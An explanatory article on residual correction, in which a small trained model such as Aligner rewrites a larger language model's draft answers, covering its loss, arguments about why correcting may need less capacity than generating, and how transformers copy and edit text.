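# Residual correction: training a small model to improve another model's draft answers

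## What does it mean to train a model to correct a draft?

Residual correction improves a language model's answers without changing the model itself. A second model, trained separately, takes the user's question and the first model's answer and writes the revised answer that the user sees. The method suits developers who cannot retrain the first model, either because it is too large or because its owner offers it only through an API, an interface that accepts and returns text but gives no access to the model's parameters (the numbers set during training). Ji, Chen and colleagues at Peking University (2024) built one such system, Aligner, to make chatbots' answers more helpful and less harmful. They trained versions with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied each to eleven other models, including GPT-4. They argue that models this small can work because improving an answer is easier than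 producing one.

The first model is the upstream model, and its answer before correction is the draft. The second model is the corrector.

### Next-token prediction and fine-tuning

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in view:

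p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1}, x)

The x after the bar is the text the model conditions on. In practice, x comes before the answer in the input, so every probability depends on it.

Supervised fine-tuning further trains a model that has already learned from a large amount of text, using chosen pairs of an input x and a target answer y. Training adjusts the parameters θ to lower the average loss, −log π_θ(y | x), over the pairs, where π_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the target. With natural logarithms, a target token with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one with probability 0.2 adds about 1.6. Most of the change to the parameters therefore comes from tokens to which the model still gives a low probability.

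### Two models in sequence

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, split the writing of an answer into two stages:

p(y | x) = Σ_{y₀} p₀(y₀ | x) · p_θ(y | y₀, x)

Here p₀ is the upstream model, y₀ is a draft and p_θ is the corrector. The sum runs over every draft the upstream model could write. As an invented example, suppose only three drafts are possible, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the corrector turns them into the right answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The two models together then give the right answer with probability 0.54 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.80. In practice there are too many possible drafts to compute the sum, so Welleck and colleagues generate one draft and correct it. The corrector can also take its own output as a new draft, and on some tasks they allowed up to three rounds.

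Training changes only the corrector's parameters, so the upstream model can be anything that returns text. The formula doesn't limit how far the final answer may depart from the draft. A corrector could ignore the draft or return it unchanged (the identity mapping) and still satisfy the formula. Any tendency to stay close to the draft must therefore come from the training examples. Welleck and colleagues favoured pairs in which the correction scored better than the draft and also resembled it, because they wanted the corrector to "make up the difference" between a draft and the best solution.

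### The corrector's loss

Aligner's training examples are Q-A-C triples: a question, a draft answer and a corrected answer, the last written by human annotators or by a strong language model. Write x for the question, y_o for the original answer, y_c for the corrected one and μ_φ for the corrector with its parameters φ. The loss is then

−log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x)

averaged over the triples. It is the loss of supervised fine-tuning with the draft added to the text on which the model conditions.

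The software change is similarly small. Ji and colleagues print the two versions side by side, and they differ in one call to the function that prepares the data. Both use the same conversation format, but where the user's turn in the ordinary version contains the question, the corrector's version begins with the instruction "Editing the following Question-Answer pair to make it more helpful and harmless", followed by the question and the draft.

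| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Training the corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the question | the editing instruction, the question and the draft |
| Target | a response | the corrected answer |
| Loss | −log probability of the response, given the input | −log probability of the corrected answer, given the input |

The question stays in the input because the draft alone is not enough to identify its errors. *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues, 2023) measures how much the original input matters for its corrector, LMCor, on a task that turns lists of facts about restaurants into short descriptions. A version trained on the drafts without the facts scored 44.5 on ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a text shares with a reference text, against 45.6 for the full version. The loss is modest, presumably because the drafts already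 repeat most of the facts.

Ji and colleagues also derive their loss from the two-stage formula. A sum of probabilities is at least as large as any one of its terms. So the probability π′ that the two models together produce y_c is at least the term for the draft in the triple, π_θ(y_o | x) · μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x), where π_θ is now the upstream model. Taking negative logarithms turns this into

−log π′(y_c | x) ≤ −log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x) − log π_θ(y_o | x)

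The last term does not depend on φ, so training can ignore it and minimize only the corrector's loss. Lowering that loss lowers an upper bound on the combined system's fine-tuning loss. Ji and colleagues conclude that this ensures effective learning of y_c, but the inequality does not establish that. The term they drop is the negative log-probability of one exact draft. For a draft of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, that term is 69, which makes the bound so high that it rules out very little. A plainer reason to use the loss is that it raises the probability of good corrections when the input contains drafts like those in the triples.

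### One correction, word by word

Suppose that someone asks how to get stains out of a white sink, and the upstream model drafts: "Rinse the sink first, mix bleach with vinegar, and scrub it well." The middle clause is dangerous, because bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine gas. A suitable correction is: "Rinse the sink first, use bleach without any vinegar, and scrub it well." The question, the draft and the correction form one Q-A-C triple. Counting each word as a token and leaving out the commas, the two answers line up like this:

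| Draft | Correction | Status of the corrected words |
|---|---|---|
| Rinse the sink first | Rinse the sink first | copied (4) |
| mix | use | new (1) |
| bleach | bleach | copied (1) |
| with | without any | new (2) |
| vinegar | vinegar | copied (1) |
| and scrub it well | and scrub it well | copied (4) |

Ten of the thirteen words in the correction come from the draft. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Here it is 3, from two substitutions and one insertion. Ji and colleagues measure how much a corrector changed a draft by dividing the edit distance by the draft's length, which gives 3/12, or 0.25, for the sink example.

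In training, the corrector predicts the thirteen words one at a time, with the question, the whole draft and the preceding words of the correction in its input. If it gives each copied word a probability of 0.99 and each new word 0.2, the ten copied words add a total of 0.1 to the loss and the three new words add 4.8. Almost all the loss left to reduce then comes from "use", "without" and "any". The loss is calculated the same way for copied and new words, so this imbalance appears only after the corrector has learned to copy.

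### What is residual about it

The residual is the difference between the draft and the corrected answer. In the sink example, it is three changed or added words. Ji and colleagues took the idea from ResNet, an image-recognition network in which each block computes a change and adds it to its input. They compare Aligner to such a block, with the draft as the input and the correction as the change added to it.

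The likeness does not extend to the arithmetic, because Aligner's corrector writes the whole answer again instead of computing a difference and adding it to the draft. A long answer with one bad word therefore still requires a full-length generation, and the corrector can make a mistake on any token it copies. It also cannot begin until the draft is finished. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025), which classes Aligner as residual correction, criticises the resulting long wait for the first token.

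Some programs that correct grammar output the difference itself. *Grammatical Error Correction via Mixed-Grained Weighted Training* (2023) describes systems that tag the tokens of a sentence with operations, such as replacing a misspelt word or appending a missing one. A simple procedure then applies the tags. The sink answer would need three such operations. In their survey *Grammatical Error Correction*, Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2022) cite speeds five to ten times those of systems that generate the full sentence, but add that single-token operations sometimes fail to capture more complicated changes. This is a serious drawback when the fault in a chatbot's answer lies in its advice.

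The difference also doesn't have to be small. In one example from Ji and colleagues, Llama2-70B-Chat refused to provide a social security number. Aligner-7B kept the first two sentences of the refusal word for word, trimmed the third and added suggestions for protecting one's own data. In another example, GPT-4's draft was a one-sentence refusal, and Aligner-13B replaced it with a paragraph that shares almost no wording with it. Both correctors were trained with the same loss, even though the second output is closer to a fresh answer than to an edit of the draft.

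### Where the method comes from

Learned correction of drafts began in machine translation. In 1994 Knight and Chander, in *Automated Postediting of Documents*, argued for detachable modules that could clean up the output of any translation program. They hoped that turning bad English into good English would be easier for a statistical system than translating Japanese. Simard, Goutte and Isabelle (2007), in *Statistical Phrase-based Post-editing*, trained a translation system on machine-translated job advertisements and their human corrections. They changed only the source data and kept the configuration and training procedure, much as Aligner later did with fine-tuning. Later post-editing systems also read the original sentence, so each training example became a triple of original, machine translation and correction. *CUNI System for WMT16 Automatic Post-Editing and Multimodal Translation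 Tasks* (2016) used 12,000 of these triples and treated the translation program as a black box. Meanwhile, researchers in grammatical error correction used the same methods to "translate" faulty sentences into sound ones, an approach that Bryant and colleagues trace to Brockett, Dolan and Gamon (2006). In 2022 Welleck and colleagues brought learned correction to the output of large language models, on arithmetic programs, sentences with required keywords and toxic text. A year later Vernikos and colleagues introduced LMCor, a 250-million-parameter model trained to select, merge and edit several drafts from a 62-billion-parameter model accessed only through an API. Aligner (2024) corrects one draft at a time, in open-ended conversation. Its paper cites LMCor but describes it only as selecting the best of several responses. More recently, *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects sentence by sentence,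 and the corrector in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) returns an empty string when it detects no harm in the draft.

The 2007 experiment also helps show when a corrector is worth having. Simard and colleagues counted the edits needed per hundred words of finished text, so lower scores are better. For French job advertisements translated into English, the commercial program's output scored 59.3. Their statistical system scored 43.9 when it translated the French directly and 41.0 when it corrected the commercial program's drafts. When the drafts came instead from a statistical translator trained on the same advertisements as the post-editor, correction left the score at 43.9. When they came from a translator trained on parliamentary debates rather than job advertisements, correction cut the score from 80.1 to 57.7, which was still much worse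 than translating the French directly. The post-editor's only input was the draft, so it could not recover what a bad draft had lost.

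## Why might correcting take less capacity than generating?

A model's capacity is how complex a function it can represent and learn from its training data, and its number of parameters is a rough guide to this. Ji and colleagues argue that a corrector needs little capacity because the draft already answers the question, so the corrector can focus on aligning that answer with human values. They state this in two sentences and do not derive it. One stronger version of the argument is based on how little information a correction contains. Another is that the upstream model's output already supplies the hard part of the function, so the corrector only has to shift it. Both arguments are much weaker when a small change to the text is hard to find.

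### How many bits a draft saves

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a text is before one reads it. Ten bits correspond to a choice among 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely texts. Write Q for the question, A for the draft and C for the corrected answer. H(C | Q) is the average uncertainty about the corrected answer for someone who knows the question, and H(C | Q, A) is the uncertainty for someone who has the draft as well. Extra information never increases uncertainty on average, so

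H(C | Q, A) ≤ H(C | Q)

To estimate the possible saving, suppose ten tokens have to change in a 200-token answer and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose the ten positions, so specifying them takes about 54 bits. Each replacement token takes log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, so all ten take about 150. The whole edit therefore takes about 204 bits, compared with about 2,990 for 200 arbitrary tokens.

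That comparison overstates the corrector's advantage, because no language model treats every token as equally likely. If a good model needs two bits per token on average, the full answer takes about 400 bits, and the edit takes half as many. The same model could also help predict the replacement tokens. At two bits each, they would take 20 bits, and the whole edit would take 74. This estimate is probably too low, since the upstream model got exactly these tokens wrong and they are presumably harder to predict than most.

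| What has to be specified | Bits |
|---|---|
| 200 arbitrary tokens | about 2,990 |
| 200 tokens at 2 bits each | 400 |
| Ten positions and ten arbitrary replacements | about 204 |
| Ten positions and ten replacements at 2 bits each | about 74 |

Even two bits a token may be an overestimate. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, called the branching factor, for several Llama models. A factor of 4 corresponds to two bits. Models with further training on instructions and human preferences had factors two to five times lower than without it, and at the start of an answer the factor could drop from 12 to 1.2. A factor of 1.2 is about 0.26 bits a token. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take about 53 bits, slightly less than the ten positions alone.

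This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the figure of 74 bits is for one way of describing an edit, and a better description could be shorter. It does mean the saving can be small. However, Yang and colleagues measured how uncertain models are about their own output, after discarding the least likely tokens at each step. A corrector has to predict text that a person or another model wrote, where the uncertainty is likely to be higher.

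### What a small model can use

A deeper problem with entropy as a guide to capacity is that it ignores how much computation a prediction takes. Suppose the upstream model always picks the most likely next token, so that each question has exactly one possible draft. Anyone with unlimited computing power could work out that draft from the question, so seeing it removes no uncertainty, and H(C | Q, A) equals H(C | Q). Yet the draft could still help a small model that can't compute it.

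Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited reader with a limited family of models, V. Their version of entropy is the lowest average loss that any model in the family can reach:

H_V(C | Q) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(C | Q)

Decrypting a message adds no information in the ordinary sense, because the plain text was always recoverable in principle, but it makes the content usable for a reader who cannot break the code. By the same reasoning, a large upstream model can turn a question into a draft from which a small corrector can predict a good answer.

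Xu and colleagues also prove that extra input never raises this limited entropy, provided that the family includes models that ignore the input. Adding the draft to the question therefore never increases the size of the smallest model that can reach a given loss. This is the most defensible form of the information argument, and unlike the plain entropy inequality, it is about capacity.

The result is still modest. The saving in capacity may be zero, and the result concerns the best model in the family, which training may not find. It also compares the corrector with a small model answering alone, whereas a useful corrector has to improve on the answers of a much larger upstream model. The corrector can match the upstream model by returning every draft unchanged, so any improvement has to come from its edits.

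Measuring how much a draft helps a small model on real data takes fairly little compute. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) estimates usable information by fine-tuning one model with the input and another without it. For a corrector, this would mean training the same small model twice on the same corrected answers, once with the question and draft and once with the question alone, then comparing the losses on new examples.

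A lower loss can come about in different ways, however, and Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, offer a way to tell them apart. They consider every program that can predict the data within a time limit and choose the one that minimizes

length of the program + average number of bits still needed to specify the data

The first part, called epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a time-limited learner extracts from the data. It is a closer measure of capacity than entropy is. The second part is what still looks random to that learner.

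Adding the draft can raise the total by at most a small constant, since a program can ignore the draft, but the best program may get longer. For example, a learner may have too little time to carry out a long calculation. Given only the question, the digits of the result look random to it, and the best program is a short one that guesses. If the draft contains worked steps, the best program may include rules for checking them, which makes it longer but leaves less unexplained. A draft can therefore make a task more predictable while giving the model more to learn. Finzi and colleagues suggest using the area under the training-loss curve above its final level as a rough estimate of program length.

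### Content and style

The second argument looks at the function that the corrector has to learn. Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Aligners*, who developed small correctors at about the same time as Ji and colleagues, represent a language model by a vector of internal scores φ(x) for each input x. The scores determine the probabilities of possible responses, and they have two parts:

φ(x) = f(x) + θ₁T₁(x) + … + θ_K T_K(x)

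Here f(x) is the content of the answer. Each T_k(x) is a direction in which the style can change, such as more polite or less biased, and the weight θ_k sets the strength of that change. Ngweta and colleagues assume that f is complex, because learning it means memorizing knowledge, and that each T_k is much simpler. A new model with the desired style would have to learn both f and T_k, while a corrector that receives φ(x) only has to add T_k(x) to it.

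Ngweta and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation. Each input is a vector of 100 random numbers, and each score is a vector of 50. The content function is f(x) = tanh(Wx), where W is a 50-by-100 matrix and tanh squeezes each result to between −1 and 1. The style directions are constant vectors with few non-zero entries. The correctors are sparse linear regressions, trained on 500 examples. They point out that 500 examples are too few to learn the full non-linear function but enough to learn the shift. W alone contains 5,000 numbers, while the shift has at most 50.

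The simulation's success follows from its assumptions. If the scores contain no noise, subtracting one vector from the other in a single pair is enough to find the shift. The experiment is a more serious test of whether several correctors can work in sequence. Applying each corrector once brought both scores above the threshold when the two styles were independent, but when the styles conflicted, repeated correction failed to do so within the limit of five rounds.

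Research on the superficial alignment hypothesis offers some support for the idea that style is simple. The hypothesis is that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge in its initial training on large amounts of text, and later training mostly changes how it uses that knowledge. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) express the hypothesis in terms of program length. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three models they tested initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%.

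So very little added information can change a model's answers a great deal. But those 545 bytes only work because a model with 32 billion parameters executes them. A program with access to the parameters can use anything stored in them by prompting the model differently or retraining it, while a text corrector has only one finished draft and its own parameters. The finding supports the view that the upstream model already contains most of what a good answer needs, but it doesn't show whether a second, smaller model can supply the rest without access to those parameters.

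The content-and-style model differs from a real corrector in the same way. In the simulation, the corrector receives the complete vector φ(x), but Aligner and the correctors that Ngweta and colleagues trained for their main experiments receive only text. Suppose the upstream model gives a probability of 0.55 to a dose of 5 mg, which is right, and 0.45 to 50 mg, but the draft happens to contain 50 mg. A corrector with access to these probabilities could use the higher one to identify 5 mg as the more likely dose. With only the text, it must have learned enough about the drug to detect the error. An API that returns token probabilities restores part of the missing information, at least for the alternatives it lists.

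After sampling, the correction is also no longer a simple addition to the scores, and it may be a considerably more complex function of the text. For example, a constant shift in the scores might make an answer friendlier throughout, but to get the same effect in text, the corrector would have to change dozens of words while keeping the grammar and the facts intact.

### What theory establishes about learning an offset

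Statisticians have studied a version of this problem called hypothesis transfer learning. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) defines it as a setting where the learner has a predictor trained on one task, the source, and a small set of labelled examples from another task, the target, but doesn't have the source's training data. A developer who wants to improve a closed chatbot with a few thousand corrected answers is in much the same position.

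A learner can correct a source predictor by subtracting its output from each target label, fitting a second model to these offsets, and adding the two models' outputs together. *Hypothesis Transfer Learning via Transformation Functions* (2016) gives an example in which the source function is sin(4πx) and the target is sin(4πx) + 4πx. A model trained from scratch has to learn both the wave and the straight line, but with a good source predictor, the second model only has to learn the line. *Transfer learning for causal forest* (2026) notes that any regression algorithm can be used for either model.

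Lin and Reimherr (2024), in *Smoothness Adaptive Hypothesis Transfer Learning*, prove how much this can help. Let n_S and n_T be the numbers of source and target examples, and d the number of input variables. The source and target functions both have smoothness m₀, which roughly counts how many derivatives they have. The offset has smoothness m, which is at least as high. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the squared error of the offset method is at most

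n_S^(−2m₀/(2m₀+d)) + ξ · n_T^(−2m/(2m+d))

The first term comes from error in learning the source function, and the second from error in learning the offset. The factor ξ is the squared size of the offset relative to the source function. Learning the target from its own examples alone gives an error of n_T^(−2m₀/(2m₀+d)).

For instance, with one input variable, m₀ = 1, m = 3, ξ = 0.1, 100,000 source examples and 1,000 target examples, the error is about 0.01 from scratch and 0.0007 with the offset, leaving out the constants. Lin and Reimherr prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors, so no other method does substantially better in the worst case.

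The theorem requires that the inputs follow the same distribution in both tasks, that m₀ be at least d/2, that the noise not produce extreme values too often, and that both samples be large, with far more source examples than target ones. The most important condition for correctors is that the offset be smoother than the target, or at least small. If m equals m₀, the offset is as hard to learn as the target, and only a small ξ lowers the error.

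The faults of a good chatbot may not meet this condition. Its training has already removed many of the errors that follow a simple pattern, and those that remain may be rare and unrelated to one another. A weak upstream model that makes one consistent error would fit the theorem better. The theorem also does not transfer directly to text, because it concerns numbers that can be added and assumes the learner can look up the source predictor's exact output for any input. Finally, it bounds the number of examples needed, and the number of parameters does not appear in it.

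Robotics comes closer to the theorem's setting, because a robot's actions are numbers. In *AnchorRefine* (2026), the first stage predicts a rough trajectory and the second learns the difference between this prediction and the demonstrated movement. On a standard set of robot tasks, these differences were much smaller on average than the original actions and varied less. The second stage also turned failures into successes more often than the reverse. This is reasonable evidence that residuals can be easier targets. But a small residual can still be impossible to learn, for example if it is only random noise around a perfect prediction.

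### What Aligner's bound proves

Ji and colleagues' own mathematics concerns a different matter. It shows that the corrector's loss plus the negative log-probability of the draft y_o is at least as large as the loss of the two models together on the corrected answer y_c:

−log π′(y_c | x) ≤ −log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x) − log π_θ(y_o | x)

By Bayes' rule, the distance between the two sides is exactly

−log P(y_o | y_c, x)

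where P(y_o | y_c, x) is the probability that the draft was y_o, given that the combined system produced y_c. The bound is tight when the final answer reveals which draft it came from, and loose when many drafts lead to the same answer.

In the earlier example with three possible drafts, the two models together give the right answer with probability 0.80, so their loss is 0.22 (using natural logarithms). If the triple contains the second draft, which has probability 0.3 and is repaired by the corrector with probability 0.8, the right-hand side of the bound is −log(0.8 × 0.3), or 1.43. This is larger than the loss mostly because the other two drafts also lead to the right answer. A corrector that repairs every draft well makes the bound looser. This is harmless in practice, but it means we can learn little about the system from the bound's value.

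The derivation in Ji and colleagues' paper cannot show that a corrector may be small. Its inequality also holds for a corrector that ignores the draft and writes each answer from the question alone. That corrector's loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and it needs as much capacity as a model that generates answers. Ji and colleagues' remark about capacity comes after the derivation but does not depend on it.

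The more recent *Forward-Free Diffusion Language Models with BPTT-Free Looped Refinement* (2026) studies models that repeatedly rewrite a complete draft, and also trains them on an upper bound of the intended loss. It proves that the optimum of this substitute loss preserves the intended distribution of texts, and that each round brings an improvement if the refinement is ideal. Both results assume that the model reaches the optimum, which limited capacity may prevent, so this gap remains.

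### Short edits that are hard to find

All these arguments work best when a small difference between the draft and the right answer is also easy to compute, but in text it often isn't. Suppose a user asks for the total of a forty-line invoice, and a 200-token draft gives 4,182 euros when the right figure is 4,192. If each digit is a token, specifying the correction takes about 11 bits, 8 to locate the wrong digit and 3 to give its replacement. But nothing in the draft's wording reveals the mistake, so the corrector has to add up the invoice to work out the correction.

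By contrast, making a cold reply to someone in distress kinder may change half the words and take hundreds of bits to encode. But the corrector can recognise the problem from the draft and apply much the same remedy as in other replies. Edit distance is therefore a poor measure of how much capacity a correction takes.

Finding a shorter edit can take more work. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), a separate model called a projector edits a student model's failed attempts at hard problems, and the student then learns from the results. Showing the projector its previous edits and asking it to try again reduced the median size of the change from 38.1 to 26.2 over two rounds, each of which required running the projector again. More of the corrections also reached the right answer. The method discards corrections that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning, since changing only the last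 line of a solution can easily make it look correct.

It helps to separate locating an error from fixing it. The uncertainty about an edit is the sum of the two:

H(edit | Q, A) = H(location | Q, A) + H(replacement | location, Q, A)

In the 74-bit version of the earlier example, 54 bits specify the positions of the ten tokens. If those tokens formed one continuous passage, it could start at only 191 places, and specifying its location would take less than 8 bits. In this sense, one bad sentence is easier to find than ten scattered errors, though the count again does not include the effort of recognising what is wrong.

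Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of problem, including sorting words and multi-step arithmetic, with the first mistake in each solution, if any, marked. GPT-4, the best of five large models at locating the first mistake or recognising that there was none, succeeded in 52.87% of cases. The people who marked the solutions for four of the tasks agreed with one another almost perfectly.

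The researchers then told PaLM 2 where the mistake was and had it rewrite the answer from that step onward. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, while restarting from a random step repaired between 5% and 22%. Knowing the location clearly helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. These figures describe models from 2023 and don't show what current models can do.

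One result supports the use of small correctors. Tyen and colleagues trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 to locate mistakes, testing it each time on a task left out of its training. It beat the large version, which had only three examples in its prompt, on four of the five tasks. On problems about tracking swapped objects, it located 37.67% of the mistakes, compared with 18% for the large version. Its accuracy was still below the 60% to 70% that the researchers estimated was needed for corrections to do more good than harm on most tasks.

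A corrector like Aligner has to learn to find errors and fix them at the same time, because its input doesn't mark which tokens are wrong. *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) trains models on a similar task. It replaces random tokens in a correct text without marking them and has the model predict the original token at every position, so each prediction determines whether a token is kept or changed. However, random replacements usually look out of place, while the errors in a chatbot's draft tend to be fluent and plausible. A model that learns to spot random replacements may therefore miss the errors in a real draft.

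### Which errors fit the argument

The case for a small corrector is strongest when the fault is visible in the draft and the same fix works for many questions, and weakest when the corrector needs knowledge or reasoning that the upstream model lacked.

| Kind of error | Locating it | Fixing it | Does the argument fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Visible in the wording | A similar change in many answers, though often to many words | Well |
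| Format | Visible by comparing the draft with the request | Mostly rearrangement | Well |
| Safety | Visible if the draft is openly harmful; otherwise requires knowledge of the danger | Often a refusal, a warning or a safer alternative | Well for open harm, less so for hidden danger |
| Fact | Requires the fact, or a source text to compare with | Often a few words | Poorly |
| Reasoning | May require solving the problem again | Easy for a local slip, hard for a wrong approach | Poorly, except for local slips |

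Safety corrections vary in how much knowledge they require. A corrector can recognise an insult from its wording, but advice to mix bleach with vinegar reads like any other cleaning tip. The correction changes only three words, and a corrector that has never learned about chlorine gas has no basis for making it. Training examples can cover many household dangers because the same few recur, but they cannot cover every drug interaction.

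*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) provides some evidence that faults in reasoning are often local. It prompts a model to repair low-scoring solutions while keeping the original strategy, and 87.8% of these attempts reached an acceptable score within three rounds. The model was repairing its own solutions, so the figure doesn't show what a smaller model could do. A separate score also selected the solutions that needed repair, so the model didn't have to work out which ones were faulty.

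Ngweta and colleagues trained separate correctors for ethics, factuality and helpfulness, all far smaller than Falcon-40B, the 40-billion-parameter model that wrote the drafts. As one would expect, the ethics correctors improved on the drafts more often than the factuality correctors did. With GPT-4 as the judge, the ethics correctors' answers beat the drafts in 61% to 73% of comparisons, and the factuality correctors' answers in only 39% to 50%. Ngweta and colleagues suggest that correcting invented facts may require more powerful correctors. But capacity may not be the whole explanation, because Falcon-40B also wrote the corrections in the training data, so a larger corrector would have learned from the same mistaken facts.

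## How does a language model copy a draft and change only part of it?

A corrector like Aligner predicts copied words in the same way as new ones, with no separate copying function. Researchers understand much of how transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, copy text. They know less about how a model stops copying to make a change and then resumes at the right place in the draft.

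### Finding the next word

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens. A head compares the current token with the earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of information from those tokens. If nearly all the weight falls on one token, the average consists almost entirely of that token's information.

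*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a pair of attention heads that work together to copy text. For example, the corrector might be revising the earlier draft, "Rinse the sink first, mix bleach with vinegar, and scrub it well", and have written "Rinse the sink" so far.

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The draft's "first" now carries the information that it follows "sink".
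2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, starts from the newly written "sink" and puts most of its weight on the token that carries this record, "first".
3. The induction head then raises the probability of "first" as the next word.

Once the corrector has written "first", it repeats the same steps to write "mix". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. Before the first layer, the draft's "first" and the new "sink" share no information, so no head could match them.

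Transformers learn to copy during ordinary training. Designers had to build copying into earlier networks, such as the pointer networks of 2015, whose outputs are positions in the input.

### How little capacity copying needs

Matching a single word isn't enough when the word occurs several times, as "the" does in most answers. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove in *Repeat After Me* (2024) that a transformer with two layers can match the last n tokens instead. It finds where that sequence occurred in the input and writes the token that followed. With a vocabulary of D tokens, this works for inputs of up to Dⁿ tokens, while the size of the model's vectors grows only in proportion to n · log D. The method fails only if the input contains the same n-token sequence twice. For a random input of length L, the probability of that is less than

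L² / Dⁿ

For 300 random letters and n = 5, this is 300² / 26⁵, or about 0.8%.

The proof shows that a small transformer can copy, but not that training will produce one that does. Jelassi and colleagues therefore trained transformers with about 160 million parameters on random strings, then tested one on strings with a repeated sequence planted in them. Accuracy began to fall only when the repeated sequence reached five tokens, so the model had apparently learned to match about five tokens at a time.

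They also prove a limit for models that compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory, such as Mamba. To copy random strings of L tokens at least half the time, such a model needs about L · log₂ D bits of memory. By the earlier estimate, 200 arbitrary tokens take about 3,000 bits. A memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits, so the limit doesn't rule out these models as correctors. Their greater difficulty was learning to copy. The best fixed-memory model needed 100 times as many training examples as the transformers. Among models already trained on ordinary text, a transformer with 410 million parameters copied passages far better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

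This supports part of the case for small correctors, since a transformer corrector needs very little capacity to copy words from the draft. It doesn't show how much capacity the corrector needs to change the other words.

### Leaving the draft and coming back

In the sink example, the correction is "Rinse the sink first, use bleach without any vinegar, and scrub it well". After "first", the induction head raises the score of "mix". For the corrector to write "use", what the rest of the network has learned about bleach and vinegar has to raise the score of "use" above that of "mix".

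Resuming copying after the change is harder to explain. The word "use" does not occur in the draft, so matching the last word finds nothing, and matching the longer context still leads to "mix". The corrector has to skip "mix" and resume at "bleach". Once it has written "bleach", ordinary matching works again.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that could help with this. These heads carry the meaning of a whole word, whereas induction heads copy one token at a time. To find them, the researchers ran a model on text that ended in a repeated word, then moved one head's output at a time into a run on unrelated text. If this raised the probability of the word's second token before the model had written the first, the head was probably carrying the whole word. Such heads could supply "bleach" after "use" because it fits the meaning, without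 an exact match on the preceding word. This is an inference, since the researchers studied copying and translation rather than edits.

The same research suggests that a corrector that relies too much on meaning could over-edit, rewording sentences that need no change. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the 32 most important token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and asked it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased instead. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and reordered the rest. In a similar test, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form.

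A model could also copy by position, writing the eighth word of the draft as the eighth word of the answer. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found signs of both methods in a small transformer trained to copy strings of two symbols. Some of its attention fell on the markers around the input, which help establish position, and some followed matching context. Position is less useful than context for editing, because each insertion shifts everything after it. In the sink example, "vinegar" is the eighth word of the draft but the ninth of the correction.

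Matching by context is less reliable when text repeats. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro strings built from short repeating patterns, and all three copied less accurately as the repetition increased. Stopping at the right point is especially hard in a long run of one letter, because the preceding few letters look the same throughout the run and don't show how many remain. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that leading models copy random text almost perfectly but often overrun or cut short such runs. They also prove that some transformer designs cannot avoid this when they calculate with limited precision. After enough repetitions, one more letter makes so little difference that rounding removes it. The prediction then stays the same, so a model that is still copying never stops. Chatbot answers are rarely this repetitive,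 but lists and tables often contain lines that begin alike.

### The correction direction in Aligner

Ji and colleagues used representation engineering to look inside their 7-billion-parameter corrector for a signal that controls how much it changes a draft. This method searches a model's internal vectors for directions that correspond to kinds of behaviour.

The researchers first had Aligner correct draft answers to a set of questions. They then ran it again on each question and draft, starting its output with either the first k tokens of the draft, as if it were copying, or the first k tokens of its own correction. They recorded the internal vectors in both cases for many values of k. The paper's formulas assign the draft's tokens to the "correction" set and the correction's tokens to the "copy" set, which looks like a mistake. Swapping the two sets would only reverse the resulting direction.

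Next, they subtracted each copying vector from the matching correcting vector, normalized the differences and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most:

V = PCA of normalized(H_correction − H_copy)

The strength of correction at layer l and output token k is then the dot product of the model's vector there with V:

r(l, k) = h(l, k) · V

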